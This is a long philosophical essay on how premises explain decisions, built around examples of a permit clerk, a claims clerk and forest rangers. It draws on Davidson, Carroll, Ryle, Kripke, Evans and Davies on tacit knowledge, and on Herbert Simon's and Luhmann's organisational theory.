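The test works when there is only one sufficient reason, as with a late form that is properly signed. Sending the clerk enough forms of each kind would show that she refuses late forms and unsigned forms. But it would not show which defect she acted on when a form had both, because a clerk who checked the date first and one who checked the signature first would refuse the same forms.

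### The climber

A premise may cause what someone does without explaining it as a reason does. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, and they would have been a reason to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Bill Brewer says that the act in this case depends causally on the reasons, but not in the right way.

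Something similar could happen to the clerk. She sees the date and knows that she has to refuse the permit. It would be her tenth refusal that morning, and the thought upsets her so much that she knocks the stamp onto the form. The form is now stamped "refused" because she believed the form was late, but she has not yet made a decision.

David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about by a route that matches the person's reasoning. He was partly concerned with cases where something goes wrong outside the person, such as when a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The death did not come about in the way the gunman had planned. The climber's case is harder because the problem arises inside him, between his thought and the movement of his hand. We could require that his belief and desire first make him want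 to loosen his grip, but that want might also unnerve him. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define acting for a reason, but less of a problem for explaining an ordinary decision, since we usually know roughly how the person goes about it. The clerk reads the date, compares it with the deadline and picks up the stamp. Her procedure doesn't include a fit of nerves, so an account of it rules out most of the strange routes from premise to decision. We may still be unable to say in general what separates following a procedure from a run of accidents that happens to match it.

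### Why the procedure cannot be one more premise

We might try to simplify matters by counting the procedure among the premises. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gives a reason why we can't do this for every procedure. Once a procedure is a premise, we need a further procedure to get from the premises to the decision, and if we add that one as a premise too, we need another, and so on without end.

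In the dialogue, the Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and asks Achilles to write down the next statement. Months later Achilles has reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

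A trainee in the permit office could behave in the same way. She agrees that the office should refuse late applications and that this one is late, but she does not refuse it. Her supervisor can add a written instruction to refuse an application whenever both are true. The trainee may accept the instruction and still do nothing, and a second instruction about how to apply the first would not help. At some point she has to go from the premises to the decision, and this step is something she does, not another premise she accepts.

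Davidson makes a similar point about real people. Someone may want a result and believe that an action is the best way to get it, but never connect the two. He sees no more reason to expect people always to act on their reasons than to expect them to draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

Carroll's puzzle is about what logic can compel someone to accept, whereas the clerk's decision is an event in the world and needs no compulsion from logic. This difference supports the same conclusion, because a process takes her from premises to decision, and we can't describe a process by listing only what goes into it. Carroll's argument still allows us to treat any particular rule as a premise. A new clerk may read "check the date first" on a card and reason from it. But she must already be able to follow a written rule, and if we put instructions for that ability on a second card,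 she will need the ability in order to use that card. *What the tortoise said to achilles*, an article in a volunteer-written encyclopedia on Fandom, quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who took Carroll's dialogue to show that learning to infer means learning to do something.

So to explain the clerk's refusal, we need her premises and a description of how she actually used them. A rule can fit all of someone's behaviour without guiding it, which is a bigger problem when nobody wrote the rule down.

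### Why this decision and not another

People who ask for an explanation usually have some alternative in mind. If the applicant wants to know why the clerk refused the permit instead of granting it, the explanation is that his form was late. But suppose the rules also allow her to send late forms to her supervisor, who can make exceptions. If the applicant asks why she refused the permit instead of sending the form on, he already knows that it was late, and that doesn't explain her choice. She may have refused because the supervisor was on holiday, or because she thought he never made exceptions.

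Hempel discusses a similar gap in an explanation by Sigmund Freud. In September, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" on a sheet of notes, under the correct date. He had recently come back from holiday and had few patients, and one had written to say she would arrive on 20 October. Freud explained the mistake as expressing a wish that the day had already come. Hempel called this a partial explanation, arguing that even if we accept Freud's theory, the wish only gives us reason to expect some slip that expresses it. It doesn't explain why Freud wrote that date in that place rather than, for example, calling another patient by her name.

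A partial explanation may still be a good one. *Beyond Rationalism How Reasons Explain Action* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a person's reasons may leave more than one action open. Her reasons then can't completely explain why she chose one of these actions over another, but they can be part of the explanation. Limits on rent and travel partly explained the nurse's choice of flat B in the same way.

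### Four conditions

To explain a decision by a premise, we need to show four things:

1. **The decider held the premise.** She took it as given when she decided, whether or not it was true. In the original case, the clerk held no premise about the signature.
2. **The premise was operative.** If she had noticed the blank line but not acted on it, it would be a premise that she held and that did not influence her.
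3. **With her procedure, it leads to this decision.** The late date leads to a refusal because she checks dates against the deadline and stamps the forms that fail. It does not lead there by upsetting her.
4. **It answers the question asked.** The date explains why she refused the permit and did not grant it, but not why she refused it herself and did not send it to her supervisor.

The second condition is usually the hardest to check, because a decision may follow from several premises the person held. The fourth condition depends partly on who is asking, so an explanation can satisfy one person but not another even when neither is wrong about the clerk.

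An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. Suppose the clerk writes to the applicant that she refused the permit because the form was late. Her explanation is faithful, but it leaves out that the form was also unsigned. Next year he may send the form on time, in February, but leave it unsigned again, and she will refuse it.

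## Arguments about what it is to have learned a premise

The permit clerk's deadline was a written rule, so anyone could read that premise before asking whether she acted on it. Suppose an insurance company hires a claims clerk and gives her no rules about water damage. She spends her first months reading old files, each stamped with its decision, and then decides claims herself. She refuses a claim for a ceiling under a dripping pipe, and later refuses claims for a rotten window frame, mould behind a shower and a rusted boiler. She pays claims for burst pipes and storm damage.

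A manager says his claims handler has learned that the policy doesn't cover gradual damage. She has never put this into words, even to herself. When he asks about a boiler claim, she says only that it didn't look like one they would pay. He may be right, but it isn't obvious what would make it true that she has learned this.

### Ryle's regress

In 1949 the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skilled action can't always involve running through a rule in one's head, as the clerk perhaps does too quickly to notice. He was attacking the "intellectualist legend", his name for the view that someone who acts intelligently first considers a proposition about what to do and then puts it into practice. Ryle pointed out that people who make good jokes can't give the recipe for them, and that a boy can learn chess by watching which moves other players allow, without ever hearing the rules.

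His main argument is a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something a person can do well or badly. To decide the boiler claim, the clerk has to pick the maxim about gradual damage out of the thousands she knows. If picking it takes intelligence, and intelligence always requires considering a proposition first, she needs a second proposition about which maxims are relevant, a third to pick the second, and so on, and she would never decide the claim. She must also apply the maxim sensibly, which raises a difficulty much like the one Carroll's Tortoise made for Achilles.

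Ryle thought that knowing how to do something is a disposition that people show in how they do it. A boy who knows how to play chess makes legal moves and protests when his opponent makes an illegal one. He also learns from his mistakes, which separates a skill from a blind habit. By this standard, the clerk knows how to deal with gradual damage if she refuses the right claims, notices when a colleague pays one by mistake, and slows down over an odd case.

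Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a woman who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She has to grasp this fact practically, since a person who has never ridden could point at a cyclist and know that riding like that is possible, yet still not know how to ride. They reject the first step of Ryle's regress, because someone can act on knowledge of a fact without separately considering it. People turn a door handle because they know it opens the door, without stopping to think about it.

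Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, replies on Ryle's behalf. If the clerk's knowledge comes into play automatically, we still need to know why it does so at the right moments, and Tanney thinks the knowledge then fails to explain the skill it was meant to. Her example is her puppy, who learned within a few days to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told to, or that he knows that he should, and here the two mean the same. Nobody would credit the puppy with grasping a proposition, and Tanney doesn't see what it would add to say that her husband grasps one when he knows how to clean up after the dog.

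Both sides of this dispute accept that the clerk can act on what she has learned without consulting it first. Simon's account depends on this, since much of what he counted as a premise comes from training. But what she has learned might not be the manager's rule, even if it leads to the same refusals.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The American philosopher W. V. Quine pressed this problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who explained people's speech by grammatical rules that they know but can't state. Quine said that behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly, as a dropped stone fits the law of falling bodies, but that a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, like a student who recites the Latin endings before choosing one. Chomsky wanted something in between. Two sets of grammatical rules can allow the same sentences,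 so if a speaker can state neither, it is hard to say what makes one of them the set that guides her. Budding (2025) restates the worry in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asking how we can be sure that a rule guides behaviour when nobody represents it explicitly.

The clerk's decisions fit at least one other rule. Slow damage has no particular date, so the claimants in the old files left the incident date blank. "Refuse claims for gradual damage" and "refuse claims with no date" therefore give the same result for every file she has read and every claim she has decided. They give different results if a family returns from a three-week holiday to find a burst pipe. The damage was sudden, but nobody knows which day it happened. If the clerk pays this claim, her decisions no longer fit the rule about dates.

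Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, drew a more general problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work in a 1982 book. In Kripke's example, someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells him he should have answered 5, because by "plus" he has always meant "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All his earlier answers fit both meanings, and any finite record of answers will fit many rules that give different answers to the next question.

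Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the man makes it true that he meant plus. He could recite a rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule as well. He could appeal to how he is inclined to answer, but some numbers are too big for him to add in a lifetime. He is also inclined to make mistakes, and we can't call an answer a mistake until we know what he meant. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact, and that we credit people with a rule when their answers agree well enough with everyone else's.

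The same argument applies to the clerk, since "refuse gradual damage until 2040, then pay for it" also fits everything she has done. But it applies equally to a clerk who reads her rule off a card, because the sceptic can ask what she means by "gradual". So it gives no special reason to doubt premises that nobody wrote down. Explaining the boiler decision also requires less than the sceptic demands, since two rules that agree until 2040 could give the same account of what she noticed about this boiler and why she refused the claim. The rule about dates and the manager's rule give different accounts. If she was following the first, she was looking at an empty box on the form, and if she was following the second, she was looking at the rust. To choose between these two rules, we have to know something about how she reached the decision.

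### A hundred states or twenty

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, proposed in 1981 that the difference lies in the causes of a person's responses. Martin Davies made the proposal more exact in 1987, and Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available.

Evans used a tiny language with 10 names and 10 predicates. Every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For example, the name for John and the predicate for "is bald" form a sentence that means John is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, a blog post from 2020, sets out three theories that all give the right meaning for every sentence. The first is a list of the 100 sentences with their meanings. The second has 21 entries, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. The third has 20, because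 it includes the method of combining in each predicate's entry.

A fluent speaker's answers fit all three theories. Evans suggested that tacitly knowing one of the theories means having a separate disposition for each word or sentence with its own entry. A speaker who knows the list therefore has 100 dispositions, and one who knows the 20-entry theory has 20. The two speakers give the same 100 responses, but they should differ in how they learn the language, forget parts of it and correct mistakes.

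| | 100 separate states | 20 component states |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She has to learn all 100 sentences | She can learn 19 and understand the other 81 when she first hears them |
| Forgetting | She can lose one sentence and keep the rest | If she forgets a name, she loses the 10 sentences that contain it |
| Finding out that a name is Harry's and not John's | She changes one sentence at a time | She changes all 10 sentences at once |

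The 19 sentences could be the 10 about John and the 10 that call someone bald, since "John is bald" belongs to both groups. Together, these sentences contain every word in the language.

Davies asked whether responses that share a pattern also share a cause. If a speaker has component states, one of them helps produce her understanding of all 10 sentences about John. By the same criterion, a learned premise is a single internal state that is a common cause of all the responses it bears on. Budding describes this way of having a rule as requiring more than behaviour that fits the rule, but less than an explicit statement of the rule that the system looks up.

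Davies found that patterns of forgetting can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has memorised the list and stores its 100 entries in a grid of memory cells, 10 by 10. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses all 10 sentences about John together, just as if she had forgotten a name. But she never had a state that stood for John. She lost the sentences together because their cells shared a nutrient supply, which would work the same way whatever the cells contained.

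Davies therefore added a test of revision. When this speaker finds out that she has one sentence about John wrong, she corrects one cell, and the nutrients do not change the other nine. A speaker with a state for the name corrects all ten. Davies also used revision to separate the theories with 20 and 21 entries, which is the difference his paper's title refers to when it asks, "can a 5% difference matter?" A speaker with a separate state for combining words could change how she reads all 100 sentences by revising that one state, while a speaker with only 20 states would have to revise each predicate.

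The test of revision rules out the nutrient case, but according to the blog post, it may not rule out every case like it. Someone may be able to invent another peculiar mechanism that makes entries change together without any of them carrying information about John. Davies would need an account of what it is for a state to carry information, and the post argues that he hasn't given a full one.

### What the criterion asks about the clerk

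If the clerk has learned that the policy doesn't cover gradual damage, a single state in her is a common cause of her refusing the claims for the pipe, the window, the shower and the boiler. If she instead has four separate habits, the manager's rule fits her decisions but didn't help produce them.

He could look for evidence in how she treats a new kind of claim. Suppose damp has slowly crumbled someone's garden wall, and she has never seen a file about a wall. With a single state she should refuse the claim straight away, but with four separate habits she would have no basis for deciding. Old records might also help. If they show that she paid all four kinds of claim in her first month and then began refusing all four in the same week, she probably learned one thing rather than four.

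But Davies's nutrients have everyday versions. Suppose she breaks her glasses and starts paying for every kind of slow damage, because she can't make out the rust and mould in the photographs. Her eyesight was a common cause of all four refusals, but it wasn't a premise. To apply the test of revision, the manager could reverse her decision about the dripping pipe and tell her, "We pay these." If one state produces all her refusals, she should start paying for rotten window frames as well.

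This test is less reliable for a person than for Evans's imaginary speakers, because the clerk can think about the correction. Even if she has a single premise, she may decide that pipes are an exception and keep refusing the window frames. If she has four separate habits, she may guess that the company has become more generous and start paying for everything. The manager would have to find out how she interpreted his remark, which brings in more premises that nobody wrote down.

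Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language differs from belief because what a speaker tacitly knows about grammar and meaning shows up only in speaking and understanding, and doesn't combine with her beliefs. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, illustrates the difference with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. We may say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but the "belief" only makes it avoid the food. A person with the same belief could also keep the food away from her family, or take small doses to build up resistance.

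The clerk's state could be of either kind. Suppose her sister is thinking of buying a house with a slow leak, and the clerk warns her that no insurer will pay for the leak. Then the clerk can use what she learned from the files for other purposes, and it looks like an ordinary belief that she had not yet put into words. If it affects her only when she has a claim form in front of her, it is more like the rat's aversion. The blog post argues that a state of this second kind has no connection with reasons or justification, and so isn't knowledge. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" but sets that dispute aside, because she is interested in what causes behaviour.

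Simon can accept either a belief or an isolated state as a premise, since he used the word loosely enough to cover habits and training. The two still explain different things. If the clerk believes that the policy doesn't cover gradual damage, citing that belief shows why refusing made sense to her. Citing an isolated state would identify what made her refuse and help us predict her next decision, but it might not show anything she saw in favour of refusing.

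### Finding the wrong common cause

The criterion can show that a single state produced the four refusals without showing what that state is about. A clerk who responds to empty date boxes also has a single state, and correcting it would also change all her decisions together. According to the blog post, Wright raised a similar objection about language, arguing that a causal structure that mirrors a theory of meaning might be sensitive only to the form of sentences. Alexander Miller replied that a theory judged by whether it delivers the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever else it mentions.

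Miller's reply works for the clerk as long as the date box and the kind of damage go together. When they don't, as with the family with the burst pipe, we can find out which one she responds to. Budding describes a real case in which a computer program correctly labelled pictures of horses by relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures it had learned from. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the program passed. Someone who wants to know what a clerk has learned from old files should therefore test her on claims unlike those files, as well as asking whether her decisions share a cause.

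### When there is no single state

A more serious difficulty arises if what the clerk learned is spread over several states. Suppose she has learned to be wary of a missing date, a stain, an old house and a claimant who waited weeks to call, and she refuses any claim with at least two of these signs.

| Claim | No date | Stain | Old house | Late call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping pipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
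| Window frame | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shower | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boiler | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No sign appears in all four claims. If she stopped caring about any one sign, every claim would still have at least two others, so she would still refuse all four. Her habit of counting signs is common to all the refusals, but she may count signs of a faked burglary in the same way, so the habit isn't a premise about gradual damage. The manager's rule describes her decisions well, but no single state corresponds to it. She therefore hasn't learned his rule, if the criterion is taken strictly.

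Davies thought that many neural networks, computer systems that learn by adjusting large numbers of connections, fail his criterion for a related reason. He required inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sets off the common cause. Budding gives the example of the phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". In such a network, each phrase produces a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the part due to "coffee" differs slightly with the context. If the two patterns share no property, the network may handle them by different routes.

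Budding proposes a weaker requirement, under which similar inputs need only produce similar patterns that the network then processes in a shared way. She argues that at least some language models meet it, citing experiments that alter their internal workings. The change seems reasonable, because the strict version would class a network that handles new sentences well with one that had memorised each sentence separately. But similarity comes in degrees, so if we accept the weaker requirement, we may have to accept that a decider can hold a premise to some degree, and that "she learned that the policy doesn't cover gradual damage" can be roughly true of a clerk.

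Budding also allows that a common cause may have no description in words, or may need a specialist vocabulary. Such a cause could meet the criterion and produce all the clerk's refusals, but nobody could yet tell a claimant what premise the clerk had used.

The clerk may not have extracted anything general from the files. Suppose that when a claim comes in, she remembers the three past files that most resemble it and does what her predecessors did in most of them. She would refuse the claim for the garden wall because it reminds her of rotten windows and damp ceilings, so success with a new kind of claim doesn't show that she holds a general premise. Removing one file from her memory might not change her decision. If her predecessors refused all three claims, at least two of the three files she then remembered would still be refusals.

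An honest explanation of this clerk's decision would cite the three files, say that she follows precedent, and describe what makes two claims similar to her, since a rusty boiler resembles a rotten window in some ways and a new boiler in others. Suppose she gives great weight to how quickly the damage happened and almost none to what was damaged. She learned that emphasis from the files too, and it affects all four refusals. If correcting it would change them together, it meets the criterion. We could then say that she has learned to treat the speed of the damage as important, but not that she has learned to refuse claims for gradual damage. If her predecessors had paid for slow leaks, the same emphasis would lead her to pay for them.

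## Field studies of where premises come from

The claims clerk got her premises, whatever they were, from files that her employer gave her to read. Her employer could instead have written her a rule, told her to consult a surveyor, or hired somebody who had learned the business elsewhere. In Simon's account, the upper levels of an organisation mostly supply other people with premises. He argued in *Administrative Behavior* that a major who doesn't fire a machine gun himself probably has more influence on the battle than any one gunner, because he decides the gunner's position and objective.

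### How an organisation supplies premises

Some premises reach a person from outside. An order is the clearest example, but Simon wrote of "influencing" people rather than "directing" them because he thought authority was only one of several ways to affect their decisions. A colleague's advice or a monthly report also supplies premises, even if the colleague or the report's writer has no right to give orders.

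Other premises come from training or loyalty, and the person already holds them when the decision comes up. In a passage that Simonsen quotes, Simon wrote that training can supply facts, a frame of reference, "approved" solutions and values. A new firefighter might learn that a certain type of roof collapses without warning, that she should study the smoke before going in, that there is a right way to open a hot door, and that people come before property. Simon thought training was useful wherever the same elements come up in many decisions. An employer can then teach something once instead of ordering it every day.

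Loyalty to a group similarly supplies values, since nobody has to tell a loyal member what to aim for. Simon also counted the criterion of efficiency as an influence. It requires people to choose the option that achieves the most among those that cost the same. He admitted that this criterion does not help anyone compare different kinds of achievement, which is what the Milwaukee administrators could not do.

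People accept an organisation's premises partly because it pays them to. In Simon's account, employees agree to let the organisation's decisions guide theirs in return for wages and other benefits, which may have nothing to do with its aims. A charity's accountant can follow its spending rules carefully without caring about its cause.

Simon concluded that almost no decision in an organisation is the work of one person. Even if one official signs it, an observer can trace its components through formal and informal channels to many others. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* discusses his main illustration, a 1923 account by Oswyn Murray of how a battleship was designed. Simon was impressed that the planners could draw on every kind of expert without the lines of authority getting in the way. The essay argues that this is far too optimistic, citing Frederick Lindemann's interference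 during the Second World War with Patrick Blackett's efforts to bring scientific analysis to the hunt for submarines. An organisation chart is therefore not enough to show whose premises went into a decision, and someone has to investigate how it was made.

### The forest rangers

In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied the United States Forest Service, which manages the national forests. He looked at five of its nearly 800 ranger districts and asked why men who worked so far from Washington, and from each other, mostly did what the agency's leaders wanted.

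A ranger sold timber, issued grazing permits, fought fires and looked after campsites, often a long way from his supervisor. Specialists in each of these subjects sent him instructions, all of which he had to fit into the same working days. Levinthal and Newark describe this as a general problem, since the detailed goals at the bottom of a hierarchy can conflict even when they all come from the same broad premise at the top.

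The ranger also lived among ranchers and loggers who wanted things from the forest, and he might come to see it as they did, which Kaufman called capture. The ranger's crew had their own ideas about how to do the work, and so did he. Finally, the Service believed in decentralisation, so a ranger who did things his own way could say that he was only using the discretion his superiors had given him.

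Written rules had the opposite effect. Kaufman called many of them "preformed decisions", because someone higher up had already decided what to do in a given kind of case and the ranger only had to recognise the case. These rules filled several volumes of the Forest Service Manual. The ranger also needed approval before acting on some larger matters, and his budget and work plans limited what he could spend on each activity.

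Rangers also had to account for their work by sending in reports and keeping official diaries of how they used their time. Inspectors visited the districts and compared what they saw on the ground with the paperwork. The Service transferred its men often, so a ranger knew that his successor would probably discover anything he had neglected or concealed.

Kaufman gave at least as much weight to what had happened to a ranger before he ran a district. Most rangers had studied forestry and arrived with many of the profession's ideas about how to manage land. The Service's recruiting material stressed the hardships of the job, which put off people who would have disliked it. Recruits then spent years working under experienced officers in one place after another. They had little time to form ties with any one town, but they found the same uniform and the same kind of colleagues everywhere. The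 Service filled its senior posts from within, so most of a ranger's superiors had once done his job.

By the time he took over a district, a ranger tended to want what the Service's leaders wanted. He could follow policy and still feel independent, because he was doing what he thought right. Kaufman also saw a danger that if everyone in an agency has learned the same premises, they may be slow to notice when those premises no longer suit conditions outside the agency.

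Suppose a rancher with a permit for 200 cattle asks to graze 250, and the ranger refuses. The Manual forbids it, an inspector might count the cattle, the ranger learned at forestry school that overgrazing ruins pasture, and he takes pride in being a good forester. Kaufman's methods can show how each of these premises reached the ranger, but not which of them moved him to refuse, because any one might have been enough. This is the same problem as the permit clerk's, with more possible reasons for refusal. If we ask the ranger, he will probably mention overgrazing, but he is unlikely to want to mention the inspector because he thinks of himself as independent.

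An observer would do better to wait for a case in which the premises support different decisions. In a wet year, for example, the pasture might easily feed 250 cattle while the permit allows only 200. If the ranger lets the extra cattle in, the rule alone is not enough to make him refuse, and his concern for the grass probably influenced his decisions in dry years. If he refuses, he is probably following the rule or thinking of the inspector. But the Service worked hard to make its rules, inspections and training consistent, and the better it succeeded, the fewer such cases an observer would find. Simon pointed out in his Nobel lecture that researchers can observe decision-making second by second. Official diaries and a few days with a ranger give a much less detailed record.

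Kaufman also had no comparison group. A second agency with the same rules and inspections, but with untrained recruits from the nearest town, would have given a better idea of how much the training contributed.

### What executives saw in a steel company

Simon and DeWitt Dearborn compared people with different backgrounds in a short study published in 1958. They used 23 executives from one large manufacturing company who were on a training course. The executives read a long case study about another business, the Castengo Steel Company. Each then wrote down the most important problem facing Castengo, the one its new president should deal with first. The table shows how many executives mentioned each of the three main kinds of problem.

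| Executive's department | Executives | Sales | Organisation | Human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 23 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

Five of the six sales executives mentioned sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. If department made no difference, there would be only a 3 to 4 percent chance that five or more of the ten mentions came from sales executives. The three people who mentioned human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. The executives were supposed to take the view of a company president, which gave them no reason to favour any department, so Dearborn and Simon thought they noticed what their own jobs had taught them to notice.

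Three of the four accountants named sales, which was not their department. But all three had jobs that involved analysing how profitable products were, so their daily work may have mattered more than their department. The study also can't rule out that people who already think about customers go into sales. Loasby offers a reason why a company might want such differences. No one set of premises suits every problem, and when people divide up the work, each specialist can develop premises that are good enough for one class of problem. The difficulty comes when a specialist has to judge a problem outside that class.

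Dearborn and Simon's finding that managers notice mainly the problems of their own field came from 23 people, so it needed repeating. James Walsh studied a larger group of experienced managers in 1988 and found little sign of this pattern. Beyer and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies and concluded that the results had differed because the procedures did. Managers notice a wider range of problems when encouraged to list more, and Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one.

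A sales executive may know that a company's lines of responsibility are a mess and still not name that as its most important problem. Which procedure is more realistic depends on the decision. A president who asks each manager for one priority before lunch is repeating Dearborn and Simon's experiment. If she gives them a week and a checklist, she will probably learn more about what they know, but less about what they would have acted on without her help.

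Walsh had supposed that experience works through belief structures, the categories into which managers sort business problems. Beyer and colleagues found no evidence of this. They also found that where experience in a field was related to what managers noticed, it mostly went with noticing less of something, and they suggested that experience may produce "selective imperception" as well as selective perception. If a manager ignores a quarrel on the factory floor because years in finance have taught him not to notice such things, his decision is explained by a premise he lacks, which a list of the premises he used would leave out.

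A field study by Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, weakens the original finding further. They found that the fields top executives had worked in had no effect on which changes they noticed outside their organisations. Top executives may differ from people lower down, since their job requires them to watch everything. On the evidence of all four studies, a department can influence which problem people name when they may name only one, but one cannot safely infer a person's premises from their job title.

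### Conclusions that arrive without their evidence

People also get premises from colleagues' conclusions. In *Organizations* (1958), Simon and James March used the term "uncertainty absorption" for cases where somebody draws an inference from evidence and then passes on the inference without the evidence.

Suppose a ranger has to report on the 40 culverts that carry streams under his roads. He looks at each one and is 95 per cent sure it will last another winter. The form has boxes only for "sound" and "unsound", so he ticks "sound" 40 times. His supervisor reports to the regional office that all the culverts in the district are sound, and an official there takes this as given and spends the repair money on a fire tower.

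Each of the ranger's ticks was reasonable. But if the culverts fail independently, the chance that all 40 will last the winter is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average two will fail. The official is reasoning from a premise that is probably false, although nobody lied to him or made a careless judgement. The ticks didn't record the ranger's doubt about each culvert, so the official can't recover it from the report.

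March and Simon noted that a person in the official's position can hardly check the conclusion for himself. He mostly has to decide how far to trust the people it came from. This gives whoever is closest to the evidence a lot of influence. Although the official has the authority to spend the money, the ranger has largely settled how the official will spend it, perhaps without knowing there was a fire tower to consider.

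Organisations need uncertainty absorption, because an official who had to inspect every culvert would have no time for the budget. Companies sometimes absorb uncertainty deliberately. If the sales and production departments each make their own forecast of next year's orders, their plans won't fit together, so managers declare one forecast official and everybody plans from it. People may then use the figure for years while privately doubting it, so it isn't quite a belief, but it is a premise in Simon's sense because they take it as given in their decisions.

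Fieldwork is well suited to finding uncertainty that was lost before a premise reached the decision-maker. Asked why he built the tower, the official can truthfully say that the culverts were sound and the money was free. His explanation is faithful and would meet every condition for explaining his decision by that premise. Only someone who followed the report back to the ranger would discover how uncertain the premise had been.

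### Control without orders

In a 1973 history of organisation theory, the American sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from Simon and March's work that people are easy to control if they take the first acceptable option, rely on precedent and look for information in the usual places. A manager only needs to control the premises of their decisions. He doesn't have to give them direct orders, as if they were idiots, or leave them alone, as if they were supermen who knew what was best for the company.

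Perrow's examples are familiar management devices. A company can change its sales bonus to get its salesmen to look after steady customers instead of chasing volume. If it needs its best people to leave sales for engineering, it may have to promote some mediocre engineers to show good salesmen that careers are now made in engineering. This method can work even if the managers don't know which individuals should move. Perrow remarked that a subordinate can think he is making a decision when someone has only switched him to a different set of alternatives.

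In his textbook *Complex Organizations*, Perrow treated control through premises as the least visible kind. People notice orders and close supervision. Standard procedures and narrow job descriptions are less conspicuous, though people can usually point to them if asked. They may be unable to identify control that works through what they take for granted.

This seems right about some of Perrow's devices but not others. A salesman knows what his bonus depends on and can work out what it is meant to make him do. The influence of vocabulary, another of Perrow's examples, is harder to see. Suppose a company records every lost order as either "price" or "delivery time". A manager who reads those records each month will think about discounts and faster delivery. It may never occur to her that customers dislike the salesmen, because the records have no category for that.

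The least visible premises are the hardest to study by interview, since people don't mention what they have never thought to question. Newcomers can help. Frank Bradbury, the chemist in Loasby's story about ICI, remembered the question about chlorine because he had only recently joined the department. His manager presumably considered it an ordinary thing to ask.

Premises can shape decisions without anyone intending to control them, though Perrow's language suggests that somebody is doing the controlling. The Forest Service would have needed trained foresters even if it had not cared about conformity. The person who designed the form for lost orders may only have wanted it to fit on one page.

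### Premises that nobody decided

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) adopted Simon's term "decision premise" and built a theory of organisations around it. He thought of an organisation as a series of decisions in which later ones take earlier ones as given. In his theory, a decision premise frames an open-ended number of later decisions without settling any of them in advance.

An organisation can decide on some of its premises. It can adopt programmes, which are either rules for certain conditions, such as the permit clerk's deadline, or goals that leave the means open. It can decide who must consult or report to whom. It can also decide whom to appoint, which Luhmann counted as choosing premises because a new official brings her own habits of judgement to every case. The Manual, the approvals and the forestry graduates in Kaufman's account fit these three kinds of premise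 well.

Luhmann added that organisations also have premises they never decided on, including culture. Suppose that at one ranger station nobody ever argues with a rancher in front of the rancher's own men. No one proposed this custom or remembers when it started. The supervisor could send round a memo against it, but that would add a new rule alongside the custom, and the rangers might go on as before. A researcher tracing the premise to its origin may find that it has no author. She can still establish that it exists, for instance by watching how the others react when a new ranger breaks it.

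People who follow such a custom may not be thinking about consequences. March contrasted choosing by consequences with a "logic of appropriateness", in which a person asks what someone in his position ought to do in this kind of situation. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on organisations and artificial intelligence, uses the contrast to criticise Simon for describing decisions too much in terms of means and ends. Simon's idea of a premise includes "rangers don't do that", but his account of how people choose, in which they look for an option with satisfactory outcomes, fits a ranger who reasons this way less well.

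The article also reports Luhmann's view that organisations construct rationality after a decision, using criteria such as efficiency to make it legitimate. If so, the minutes of a meeting may give a cost target as the reason for a decision, although nobody thought of the target until the secretary wrote the minutes. A researcher who relied on the files would record the target as a premise, but one who had sat through the meeting might notice that the target came up late or not at all.

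*Making Choices Rational* cites against Simon a study of the computer chip company Intel by the management scholar Robert Burgelman. In the study, Intel's strategy had changed long before its managers formally decided to change it. Intel had made its name in memory chips, but it allocated production capacity to whatever earned the most per silicon wafer. As competition made memory less profitable, planners gave more and more of that capacity to microprocessors. By the time top managers decided in the mid-1980s to give up the company's main memory business, little of it was left.

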